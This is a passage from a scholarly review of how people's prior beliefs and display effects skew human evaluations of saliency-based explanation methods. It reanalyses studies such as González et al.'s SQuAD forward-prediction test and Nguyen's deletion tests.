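Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people set a threshold of −1 for believable conclusions, they accept 98% of the valid ones and 84% of the invalid ones, a gap of 14 points. If they set a threshold of 0.5 for unbelievable conclusions, they accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. The gaps differ even though the two means are equally far apart in both cases, which means people are equally good at telling valid from invalid arguments.

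Klauer and Kellen replied that belief bias is more than a readiness to agree. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), a later meta-analysis by researchers from both sides, combined 22 studies in which 993 people judged syllogisms and rated their confidence. People's estimated ability to tell valid from invalid arguments was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the data favoured the hypothesis of practically no difference by a factor of about seven.

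This average combines results that differ between people and between problems. Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not simple ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias* lists higher cognitive ability and unlimited time as further conditions for an effect on accuracy. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) also found that the effect depended on people's cognitive ability and thinking style.

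A pure shift in responses may occur either because people set a lower threshold for accepting believable arguments or because such arguments seem stronger to them, whether valid or not. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) favour the lower-threshold account in *Belief bias is response bias*.

### How belief can choose the winner

A simple model shows what belief can do to a comparison of explanation methods. Suppose participants answer a share $b$ of the items from belief and use the explanation for the rest. Write $a$ for how often the classifier gives the answer that people expect, and $s$ for how often people are right when they use the explanation. Their score is then

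$$\text{score} = b\,a + (1-b)\,s$$

Suppose that people using method A answer 70% of items from belief and are right 90% of the time when they use the explanation. With method B, they answer only 40% from belief, but the explanations are a little less clear, so they are right 80% of the time when they use them. If the classifier gives the expected answer 90% of the time, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90. The other scores follow in the same way:

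| Method | $b$ | $s$ | Score when $a$ = 0.90 | Score when $a$ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| No explanation | 1 | – | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The two methods tie when 70% of the classifier's outputs match people's expectations ($a$ = 0.7). A wins above that share and B wins below it, so B would win by 0.68 to 0.62 if half of the outputs matched.

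A's first win means little, because the bottom row shows that A scores no better than no explanation at all. B scores worse because it leads people to replace a guess that is right 90% of the time with a reading of the explanation that is right 80% of the time. Someone who needs to predict this classifier on ordinary texts could therefore do without explanations. B is the better choice for finding the classifier's unexpected outputs, since it would score 0.48 on those alone, compared with 0.27 for A.

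A single score can't show whether people used the explanation, because many combinations of $b$ and $s$ produce the same score. Scores at two different levels of agreement can show this if $b$ and $s$ stay the same. For method A, the score falls by 0.525 when agreement falls by 0.75. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.7, the share of items answered from belief. In a real experiment, $b$ would probably change too, because participants who see a classifier repeatedly give strange answers will learn not to trust their first guess.

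The ranking can also reverse if people use every explanation but one display makes them readier to assume that the classifier will behave as expected. Suppose two displays convey the same amount of information, with means of 1 and 0 as in the signal detection example, but people's threshold for predicting the expected answer is −1 with the first display and 0.5 with the second. If the classifier gives the expected answer 90% of the time, people are right about 90% of the time with the first display and 69% with the second. If it does so 15% of the time, they are right about 28% of the time with the first and 69% with the second. The choice of items can therefore determine which display scores higher, whether people ignore explanations or only lean towards the expected answer.

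### Which existing tests are vulnerable?

Someone who correctly judged every film review in a random sample from Nguyen's study would match the classifier 83.2% of the time without looking at any explanations. González and colleagues point out that Nguyen's participants had no training phase to learn how the explanations related to the predictions. They think these participants probably relied on their prior knowledge alone.

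Hase and Bansal avoided much of this problem by balancing right and wrong predictions. But González and colleagues object that Hase and Bansal's forward test showed no explanations for the test items. This made the task hard to learn, and people who can't learn how a model behaves rely on their prior beliefs instead.

In the simple model, answering from prior belief shrinks the differences between methods. If people answer 80% of items from belief with either method, a true ten-point difference in how well they use the explanations becomes a two-point difference in the scores. This may be one reason Hase and Bansal found so few clear gains. Giving people the explanations during the test would avoid the problem, but it could reveal some of the answers.

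Another solution is to use tasks about which people have no prior beliefs. González and colleagues mention experiments set in invented worlds, including one in which a system recommends recipes and medicines to aliens. Participants don't know what medicine an alien needs, so they have to use the explanation. But such tasks are very different from reading ordinary text, where people bring expectations to every sentence. González and colleagues instead kept real text and added a model that rarely gave the answer people expected.

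### People expect the model to think as they do

People may combine their beliefs with the explanation, rather than answering from only one of them as the simple model assumes. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes a mathematical theory of this process. In this theory, people start by assuming that an AI system will make the same decision they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer and shift towards the answer with the closest match.

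Write $x$ for the input, $c$ for a possible output and $e$ for the explanation. The updated belief follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is how likely the person thinks output $c$ is before seeing the explanation. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is how likely the person would be to give this explanation for $c$. It falls exponentially as the explanation becomes less similar to $e^P_c$, the person's own explanation for $c$:

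$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\!\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c))\big]$$

The rate $\lambda$ sets how strongly people react to a mismatch. Yang and colleagues compare explanations by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 here. When two explanations each mark five words equally strongly, their similarity is the fraction of the five words that they share.

The theory was written for images, but the Steve Martin review shows how it could work for text. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the classifier called the review negative. The explanation marks five words. Four of them are among the five that the reader would mark to justify "positive", but only one is among the five for "negative". The similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of 0.6. With a rate of 5, the odds of "positive" become

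$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times e^{5 \times 0.6} \approx 2.23$$

which is a probability of about 0.69. The explanation has changed the reader's mind. If the reader had started out 99% sure of "negative", the same explanation would have raised the probability of "positive" to only 0.17.

The theory implies that plausible explanations could beat faithful ones in a forward-prediction test. The atheism classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Few readers would mark those words to justify either class, so both similarities would be close to zero and a faithful explanation would barely change readers' priors. An explanation that marked sensible words for the predicted class would move readers toward the classifier's prediction, even if the classifier had ignored those words. People who saw enough examples might learn that the classifier associates "Posting" with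 atheism, but the theory doesn't cover this kind of learning.

### A test with images

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photos, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photo, participants chose which of two labels, one true and one wrong, the classifier had given. A control group of 41 people saw only the photos, while 46 others also saw maps of the regions that mattered to the classifier. Separate groups outlined the regions they considered important for each label, which provided the human explanations that the theory requires.

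Without explanations, people expected the classifier to choose the true label 73% of the time, although it did so for only about a third of the photos. Explanations raised the share of correct guesses about the classifier's choice from 33% to 47% when the classifier was wrong, but lowered it slightly, from 86% to about 83%, when the classifier was right.

Explanations improved the guesses by an average of eight points across all the photos, but this gain depends on the classifier's high share of errors. If the classifier had been right on 90% of the photos and the two effects had stayed the same, the explanations would have seemed slightly harmful, with an average change of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 14 = −1.3 points.

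The theory's predictions of how often people would guess correctly on each photo had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the results. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it partly reflects the prior, which the researchers measured on the same photos using the control group. A version with only the prior did significantly worse, but its mean squared error was only 0.014 higher, with probabilities measured from 0 to 1. So the evidence that people start from their own judgement is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula by which they update it.

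The study used one classifier and one explanation method, so it did not test whether the theory can predict which of several methods people will use best. Yang and colleagues also note that applying the theory to text needs further research. One difficulty is that similarity between words depends on their meaning. If a reader would mark "funniest" and the explanation marks "hilarious", the two selections share no words, but the reader would surely take both as signs of a positive prediction.

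Researchers would also need people's explanations for every possible label, whereas existing human rationales cover only the gold label.

### Colour, length and opinion

The theory assumes that people interpret the explanation as its designers intended. Schuff and colleagues tested this with highlighted text. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences, with the words shaded in different strengths of red, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shading was random, so a word's length or meaning gave no information about its score.

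Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But they also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose during the experiment.

Words with strongly positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings than their colour justified. Schuff and colleagues think people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to their own judgement. The workers' comments support this. One worker could not see why a full stop shaded red would matter and rated it 3.

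The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
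| Order in the experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, position | No | Yes | No |

Only word length had an effect in all three studies. The sentiment effect, the clearest sign of belief bias, appeared in one of the two studies that tested it. Integrated gradients may give high scores to words with strong sentiment, which would make it harder to separate the effect of a word's colour from that of the reader's opinion. For now, there is stronger evidence that the look of the display distorts people's reading than that their opinions do.

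### Attempts to correct the display

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the third study. In one, they used the ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the colour of those words weaker or stronger to compensate. In the other, they replaced the shading with a bar chart above the text, so that long words no longer had more colour than short ones.

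The bar chart almost eliminated the effect of word length. The adjusted colours eliminated the drift in ratings during the experiment, but introduced a different bias related to word length. Neither correction removed most of the other effects. People still judged each word relative to the others in its sentence when they saw the bar chart, although the researchers had expected the fixed top and bottom of each bar to prevent this.

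Opinions are likely to be harder to correct for than visual effects, because they differ between readers. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a display might have to adapt to each person. Once the colours are adjusted, the display also no longer shows the method's actual scores, so a designer would have to be confident that the correction works for the intended readers.

### The influence of neighbouring words

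The importance score shown for one word can also affect how people judge the word next to it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave 100 crowd workers a similar rating task with sentences from Wikipedia, which contain many fixed phrases. Of these workers, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw scores from SHAP.

With random scores, a word's perceived importance moved towards that of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. For example, if "New" had a strong colour and "York" a moderate one, people would tend to overrate "York". If the two words did not form a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour made a word seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people read a phrase as a unit but compare unrelated words with each other.

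The details changed with SHAP scores. The word to the right within a phrase affected the rating, in a direction that depended on how strongly the rated word was coloured. Neighbouring words and word length mattered in both experiments. But Jacovi and colleagues say their study proves only that such effects exist in one common setting, and they recommend testing other displays and readers separately.

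These distortions could favour some explanation methods over others. If one method tends to pick long words or whole phrases, people may see its explanations as stronger than its scores justify. Schuff et al. and Jacovi et al. asked people to rate single words, not to predict the model's output, so it is still unknown how much this effect would change a ranking of methods.

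## Did the best method change when prior beliefs were controlled?

In the published results of González and colleagues, integrated gradients helped people most when a model usually gave the answer they expected, and the vanilla gradient helped most when the model rarely did. This reversal appears only after the researchers leave out each participant's first 15 answers, and there were so few participants that it could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people chose the better of two models, and the vanilla gradient had a much larger advantage, but it is less clear that prior beliefs caused this advantage.

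### Three models that answer questions

The experiments used reading comprehension instead of text classification. The model receives a question and a passage, and answers by selecting a run of words from it. The 120 questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of about 150,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Participants could read each passage and look for the answer themselves, so they usually had a definite belief about which answer a good model would select.

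González and colleagues used three models that differed in how often they gave the expected answer. The accurate model was BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which answered about 75% of the questions correctly. The weaker model was TinyBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, whose F1 score for overlap with the correct answers was about 20 points lower.

The third model was BERT trained to always answer with the question's last word, taken from where it first appears in the passage. For example, the correct answer to "when was the latin version of the word norman first recorded?" is the 9th century, but this rule gives "recorded". This model was right on only about 15% of the questions, so anyone who expected sensible answers would usually guess wrong.

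The researchers also tested versions of the passages with a distractor, an added sentence that misleads models but rarely misleads people. An invented example for the Norman question is a sentence about when the Greek version of the word "Saxon" was first recorded. Distractors lowered the accurate model's F1 score from 0.79 to 0.66.

González and colleagues chose the two explanation methods, vanilla gradient and integrated gradients, partly for their speed. They highlighted the ten tokens with the highest scores for the start and end of the model's answer.

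### Guessing the model's answer

The first experiment was a forward-prediction test with 123 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker answered 35 questions about one model and saw only vanilla gradient explanations, only integrated gradients explanations or no explanations. After each guess, the worker saw the model's real answer and could learn from it. Workers often selected slightly different words than the model did, so the researchers judged by hand whether each guess matched.

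The main results leave out each worker's first 15 guesses, which the researchers treated as training. The table gives the percentage of the remaining guesses that matched the model's answer, then the percentage that matched the correct answer.

| Model and passages | Model's answer: no explanation | Model's answer: integrated gradients | Model's answer: vanilla gradient | Correct answer: no explanation | Correct answer: integrated gradients | Correct answer: vanilla gradient |
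|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, original | 45 | 84 | 79 | 46 | 88 | 81 |
| Accurate, distractors | 38 | 52 | 49 | 48 | 35 | 60 |
| Rule-following, original | 16 | 58 | 69 | 48 | 22 | 6 |
| Rule-following, distractors | 12 | 63 | 72 | 34 | 18 | 15 |

Without explanations, workers hardly ever discovered the rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every guess. They kept giving the correct answer about half the time on the original passages. Both methods helped a great deal. Every improvement over no explanation was statistically significant except the vanilla gradient's on the accurate model with distractors.

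Integrated gradients led by five points on the accurate model, but the vanilla gradient led by 11 points on the rule-following one. González and colleagues conclude that the standard practice of testing only the accurate model would have identified the wrong method as best for cases where people can't rely on their prior beliefs.

Distractors did not reverse the ranking. With the accurate model, integrated gradients still led by three points. But the two groups made different mistakes. People using the vanilla gradient gave the correct answer more often than the model's (60% against 49%), while those using integrated gradients gave the model's answer more often (52% against 35%). The vanilla gradient group therefore seems to have relied more on its own reading of these passages. With the rule-following model and the original passages, however, the integrated gradients group gave the correct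 answer more often, so neither method consistently stopped people from relying on their own beliefs.

On the rule-following model with original passages, workers using integrated gradients averaged 17 seconds per question, while those using the vanilla gradient averaged 33. Some of the gap in accuracy may therefore come from differences in effort.

### Is the reversal larger than chance?

With 20 answers from each of 123 workers, there were 2,460 answers in the main analysis, or about 205 for each of the 12 combinations of model, passages and display if the groups were equal. For two groups with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ independent answers each, the size of the gap in standard errors is

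$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)/n}}$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. On the original passages, the results are as follows.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model: lead of integrated gradients | 5 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Rule-following model: lead of vanilla gradient | 11 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Change in the gap between the two models | 16 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

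The first lead could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that integrated gradients are better for the accurate model. The test in the last row shows that, under these assumptions, the difference between the methods depends on the model. Including the passages with distractors strengthens this result slightly, to a $z$ of about 3.1.

González and colleagues report that the 11-point gap is significant under Tukey's test, which requires a larger gap when there are more comparisons. If the test covered all 12 groups, a significant gap would have to be at least about 3.3 standard errors, but this one is only 2.3 under the assumptions above. Their result may come from a smaller set of comparisons or from unequal groups.

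A more serious problem is that the answers were not independent. Each worker gave 20 of them, and a worker who understands the model will do well on most. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a group's average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (20-1)\rho$$

A correlation of 0.05 lowers the $z$ for the change in the gap from 2.6 to 1.9, and a correlation of 0.1 lowers it to 1.5. González and colleagues ran their test on the average accuracy for each question, which doesn't account for such a correlation.

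The real correlation could be much higher, because anyone who spots the rule can predict nearly every answer. If six out of ten people using the vanilla gradient spotted it and got 95% right, while the other four got 30% right, their average would be 69%, as in the experiment, but the correlation would be about 0.47. The 11-point gap would then amount to fewer than two extra people in ten spotting the rule. Each group had only about ten people, so such a gap would often arise by chance.

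*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* provides evidence that people do divide in this way. Its 200 participants used highlights to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, a task in which prior knowledge was no help. Less accurate highlights reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of lowering everyone's accuracy evenly. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance.

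A statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions would give a better answer, but fitting one requires the individual responses. Schuff and colleagues fitted such a model to their ratings of highlighted words. Until someone does the same here, the reversal in the first experiment is suggestive at best.

### The first 15 answers

In the study's appendix, which gives results for all 35 answers, the vanilla gradient led on both models. It scored 82% against 71% on the accurate model and 64% against 34% on the rule-following one. It also led on both sets of passages with distractors.

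The two sets of averages give a rough estimate of people's accuracy on the first 15 questions. If every answer counts equally, this early accuracy is (35 × overall accuracy − 20 × later accuracy) / 15. For integrated gradients on the accurate model, this gives (35 × 0.71 − 20 × 0.84) / 15 = 0.54. Rounding in the published figures could shift these estimates by up to two percentage points.

| Model (original passages) and display | First 15 answers, estimated (%) | Last 20 answers (%) | All 35 answers (%) |
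|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no explanation | 64 | 45 | 53 |
| Accurate, integrated gradients | 54 | 84 | 71 |
| Accurate, vanilla gradient | 86 | 79 | 82 |
| Rule-following, no explanation | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| Rule-following, integrated gradients | 2 | 58 | 34 |
| Rule-following, vanilla gradient | 57 | 69 | 64 |

Participants understood the vanilla gradient almost immediately. They did badly with integrated gradients at first, especially on the rule-following model, where they got almost nothing right before improving greatly. González and colleagues note that participants seemed to need more training with integrated gradients, and suggest that the highlights included words participants found irrelevant.

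They removed the first 15 answers on the grounds that accuracy rose at around that point with both methods. That fits the results for integrated gradients, but accuracy with the vanilla gradient seems to have fallen, from 86% to 79% on the accurate model and from an estimated 68% to 49% on the same model with distractors. Removing the early answers therefore favoured integrated gradients over the vanilla gradient.

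Leaving out a training period is reasonable if the aim is to measure what practised users can do. But the researchers chose the cut-off after looking at the results, and they report no results for other cut-offs. A slightly earlier or later cut-off might have changed which method did best on the accurate model.

More practice could also change the ranking on the rule-following model. Integrated gradients gained 56 points on that model between the two periods, and the vanilla gradient gained 12. An average over the last 20 answers doesn't show whether people using integrated gradients were still improving. If they were, they might have caught up after another 20 questions, and integrated gradients would then lead on both models.

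The early answers are probably more relevant to someone who sees explanations only occasionally, and the vanilla gradient did much better on those whether or not the model behaved as expected. Controlling for prior beliefs changes the size of its lead on the early answers, but it is still the best method.

### Was belief the cause?

People matched the accurate model 84% and 79% of the time with the two explanation methods, but 45% of the time without explanations. If they had been answering only from belief, they should have done about as well without explanations. The explanations therefore clearly accounted for much of their success, even in the condition where belief was supposed to make the task easy.

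This is partly because people without explanations often failed to give the correct answer. They answered 46% of the last 20 questions correctly, compared with about 74% of the first 15 by the same calculation as above. The passages did not get harder for this group alone, so something about the participants must have changed.

González and colleagues suggest that when people see a mostly accurate model make unexplained errors, they start to expect more errors but don't know when they will occur. To predict an error, they would have to give an answer they believed was wrong. Boredom would have a similar effect, and the data can't distinguish the two. Either way, the later baseline is a poor measure of how well people could predict this model from belief alone.

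Prior belief still seems to have mattered when people had explanations. The accurate model was right on about 75% of the questions, while people shown integrated gradients highlights gave its answer 84% of the time and the correct answer 88% of the time. These figures imply that people nearly always gave the correct answer when the model was right. When it was wrong, they must have given the correct answer about 55% of the time and the model's answer about 40% of the time, despite seeing the highlights.

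This assumes that the model was also right on 75% of the last 20 questions. By the same reasoning, people shown the vanilla gradient predicted between 16% and 46% of the model's errors. That range is too wide to show which method was better at revealing them.

The vanilla gradient's lead on the rule-following model may also have little to do with prior beliefs. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT classifiers to follow a similar kind of rule, based on planted words. The vanilla gradient ranked the planted words highest with a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 when the numbers for each word were combined by a norm. The best version of integrated gradients ranged from 0.47 to 0.99, and versions with an all-zero baseline ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

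If the same is true of the rule-following model, people did better with the vanilla gradient because it marked the right words more often. Replacing the accurate model changed how well people's beliefs predicted the answers, and may also have changed how faithful each method was. González and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they don't report which baseline they used for integrated gradients or how they combined the numbers for each word. Those settings made a large difference in tests by Bastings and colleagues, where averaging the vanilla gradient's signed numbers lowered its precision to between 0.34 and 0.46.

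The workers' correct answers give some evidence that prior beliefs played a role. On the original passages, people using integrated gradients gave the correct answer instead of following the rule more often than those using the vanilla gradient (22% against 6%). This could explain most of the vanilla gradient's 11-point lead in predicting the model. With distractors, the figures were 18% and 15%, so relying on prior beliefs can't explain much of the vanilla gradient's nine-point lead there.

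### Choosing the better of two models

In the second experiment, a model-selection test, another 48 workers compared the accurate model's highlights with those of a worse model, shown in shuffled order. Each worker judged 30 pairs, so each figure in the table is based on 360 answers from about 12 workers. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Models compared | Integrated gradients (%) | Vanilla gradient (%) |
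|---|---|---|
| Accurate and rule-following | 95 | 89 |
| Accurate and weaker | 52 | 85 |

When the worse model followed the odd rule, people could tell the models apart with either method. González and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods, although the six-point gap would be about three standard errors if all answers were independent. Either the answers were strongly correlated or the researchers used a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5%.

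When the worse model was TinyBERT, people using integrated gradients did little better than chance, while those using the vanilla gradient did almost as well as before. The 33-point gap is about ten standard errors if the answers are independent, about five if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, and about 2.6 if the correlation is 0.5. The gap would be statistically insignificant only if the correlation were almost perfect.

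That extreme case is unlikely but possible. The accurate model was the right choice every time, so workers who preferred the look of its highlights could have been right on nearly all 30 pairs, and those who preferred the other model's highlights could have been wrong on nearly all of them. If the workers were split evenly between the two preferences, their average would be close to 52%. Publishing each worker's score would show whether this happened.

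Participants also described how the worse model would fail, and the researchers sorted all 1,440 comments into categories. In the easier comparison, 70% to 80% of comments were generic, such as that one model was wrong. In the harder comparison, participants complained of irrelevant highlights in about half of their comments on integrated gradients, compared with about 15% for the vanilla gradient. One participant noted that a model had marked some important words but also punctuation in the question.

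González and colleagues infer that people can use their beliefs to reject a model that behaves absurdly, but have to think more carefully when both models seem sensible. That may be true of integrated gradients, but it fits the vanilla gradient less well. Half of the comments on the vanilla gradient were still generic, and the researchers suggest that the harder comparison may have been easy with this method.

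Participants can also use their beliefs in the harder comparison. TinyBERT makes more mistakes than the accurate model, so a participant who knows the correct answer can choose the display that highlights it. One participant commented, "The answer requires a year; it hasn't highlighted any years", judging the model by what a good answer would look like. The vanilla gradient may have won because its highlights made this kind of judgement easy.

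This experiment gives developers choosing between two plausible models a good reason to prefer the vanilla gradient over integrated gradients, at least for models like these. It is weaker evidence about belief bias. The results would look much the same if integrated gradients produced noisier highlights for both BERT and TinyBERT, because even noisy highlights could expose a model that always picks the question's last word.

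### Other methods, readers and models

The study compared only two of the dozens of available methods, and both use gradients. LIME or Shapley values might have beaten both on every model. González and colleagues call their work a case study and say that other tasks might need different controls, so they do not offer it as a general ranking.

The participants were crowd workers who were not required to know anything about neural networks. An engineer might know that a highlighted comma can matter to a model, and so might get more from integrated gradients. González and colleagues accept this and leave open whether integrated gradients gave the more faithful explanations. But they argue that researchers commonly test explanations on non-experts, so it matters if the conclusions of such tests change so easily. Schuff and colleagues, who also recruited laypeople, urge researchers to check whether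 findings about highlighted text hold for their own readers.

A model that answers with the last word of the question suits the purpose of the experiment, but nobody would deploy it. Real models tend to be right most of the time and fail on particular kinds of text, which makes unusual behaviour harder to notice. TinyBERT is a more realistic example of a bad model, but the researchers did not use it in the forward-prediction test.

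Highlights can also reveal the answer. A reading-comprehension model answers with words from the passage, and those words are often among the ones that influenced it most. A participant could do well on the rule-following model without understanding the rule, by picking a highlighted word that appeared in both the question and the passage. The early results are consistent with this, since people using the vanilla gradient correctly predicted about 57% of the first 15 answers, before they had much chance to learn.

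González and colleagues reply that they limited both methods to ten tokens. This makes the comparison fairer, but one method may still include the answer in its ten tokens more often than the other. If so, the test partly measures how well each method identifies the answer. That is useful to someone who wants to know what the model will say but can't see its output, though in practice users nearly always can.

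*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested explanation methods on a task where people have few prior beliefs to rely on. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 90% for BERT. The study's 173 participants guessed which label a classifier had given each review, and saw highlights only after guessing, so the highlights could not give away the answer. They guessed BERT's output correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. The methods made no measurable difference under these conditions.

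Participants also edited reviews to change BERT's prediction. While they could see the highlights, integrated gradients raised the share of successful edits from 15.0% to 23.6%. On new reviews without highlights, the shares were 12.4% and 13.6%, so little of the benefit remained. The explanation that worked best on those reviews, at 31.6%, combined highlights from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT with a list of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class. Arora and colleagues did not test the vanilla gradient, but their results suggest that much of what people gained from highlights in the 2021 forward-prediction test might disappear once the highlights were removed.

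### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

No one appears to have published a replication with the same models and methods. The closest later study, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), also used SQuAD questions, though from an earlier version of the dataset. It tested whether 136 people could tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with half of the answers wrong. Some participants saw explanations from ChatGPT, integrated gradients or a version of LRP, some saw explanations made by people, and others saw none.

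Participants rated integrated gradients lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the group that used them performed best. The differences in performance between groups were not significant, so this does not prove that integrated gradients are better. Two control groups without explanations also did better than the groups with LRP, ChatGPT or human highlights. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to perform better, as would be expected when half its answers were wrong.

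Pafla and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer. An unconvincing one may help them avoid this by making them doubt the AI, regardless of what it reveals about the model. In the 2021 model-selection test, the irrelevant highlights from integrated gradients made it harder to choose the better model, but similar highlights could help people spot wrong answers.

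The 2021 study measured how accurately people predicted or chose between models, not which explanation method they preferred. Each participant saw only one of the two methods, so no one compared them. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) nevertheless cites the study as showing that belief bias affects which method users prefer.

Experiments with image classifiers provide a looser parallel. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the vanilla gradient was one of the worst methods for helping people detect a classifier's bias, but the best for helping them learn how a classifier sorted leaves. Most people probably know much less about classifying leaves than about the animals in the bias test, so the vanilla gradient may again have done better where beliefs were less useful. But the two tasks also differed in their images and in the classifiers' strategies. On a third task, no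 attribution method was better than no explanation at helping people understand a classifier's failures on everyday photos.

It remains unclear whether controlling for prior beliefs changes the ranking of particular methods, because the later studies either tested different methods or gave people different tasks. There is better evidence for the general concern that people can pass a test of explanations without using them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when language models take the place of people.

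## Does the ranking of methods for text classifiers change where the model is wrong?

Some methods rank differently on texts that the classifier gets wrong, but there are few such texts, and the largest change could be due to chance. Most of the evidence comes from a 2018 experiment by Nguyen, who collected 15,300 guesses about a neural network's output and reported the results separately for right and wrong predictions.

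Model errors are useful because people who answer from belief will usually guess the network's output wrong on them. Suppose again that people answer a share $b$ of items from belief and are right with probability $s$ when they use the explanation. If their beliefs always match the gold label, then

$$\text{score on correct predictions} = b + (1-b)\,s, \qquad \text{score on errors} = (1-b)\,s$$

The two scores differ by $b$, so a method that people ignore would score very well on correct predictions and very badly on errors.

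The difference will probably overstate $b$, because misclassified texts tend to be harder. They often contain evidence for both classes, so their explanations may be less clear even to people who rely on them completely.

### Nguyen's experiment

The texts were film reviews and posts from two online newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism. The network had 512 hidden units and labelled 83.2% of the test reviews and 93.9% of the test posts correctly.

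Nguyen sampled up to 50 texts for each of four outcomes: true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. The network made too few errors to fill both error groups, with only 62 misclassified reviews and 44 misclassified posts, about as many as its accuracy implies for each full test set. Even so, errors made up 38% of the sampled reviews and 31% of the sampled posts. A participant who always gave the gold label would therefore have scored 62% on reviews and 69% on posts.

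The participants were workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, 445 for the reviews and 406 for the posts. They saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and earned three cents for each guess at the network's output. Five workers judged each version.

The highlights came from word omission, LIME with 500 or 5,000 altered copies of the text (LIME-500 and LIME-5000 below), a gradient method, or a random choice of words. The gradient method is called the signed gradient below because, unlike the vanilla gradient, it keeps the sign of the derivative. Nguyen calls it saliency.

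### Deleting words until the prediction changes

Before involving any workers, Nguyen scored the methods with two deletion tests. The first is the switching point, the share of a text's words that one must delete, starting with the highest-scoring, before the predicted label changes. For a text $x$ of $n$ words, with $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ for the text without its top $k$ words,

$$\text{SP}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\{k : \hat{y}(x_{\setminus 1..k}) \neq \hat{y}(x)\}$$

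If deleting 30 words of a 500-word review changes the label, the switching point is 0.06. A lower switching point is better. The measure doesn't require gold labels or probabilities, so it works on any classifier that outputs a label.

The second test is a version of the AOPC that deletes the top ten words one at a time and averages the drops in probability, where a higher score is better.

| Method | Posts: switching point | Posts: AOPC | Reviews: switching point | Reviews: AOPC |
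|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 0.223 | 0.1418 | 0.0639 | 0.2439 |
| Omission | 0.266 | 0.1422 | 0.0644 | 0.2440 |
| LIME-5000 | 0.259 | 0.1391 | 0.0664 | 0.2425 |
| LIME-500 | 0.533 | 0.1279 | 0.1973 | 0.2125 |
| Random words | 0.888 | 0.0110 | 0.6843 | 0.0083 |

The top three methods are close together, while LIME-500 is clearly worse. On posts, using 5,000 copies instead of 500 halves the share of words one has to delete.

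Nguyen also tested the methods on logistic regression, a linear model for which each word's true contribution is known and omission gives the ideal ranking. On reviews, the ideal ranking had a switching point of 0.045, compared with 0.047 for LIME-5000 and 0.175 for LIME-500. This is further evidence that a poor result for LIME may come from using too few copies.

### Rankings for right and wrong predictions

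Nguyen published the workers' accuracy for each of the four outcomes but did not rank the methods separately by whether the network was right. The table below uses those figures to calculate accuracy separately for the network's correct predictions and its errors, weighting each outcome by its number of guesses. Accuracy is the percentage of guesses that matched the network's output. Combining the two groups with the same weighting reproduces the overall accuracy that Nguyen reports for every method.

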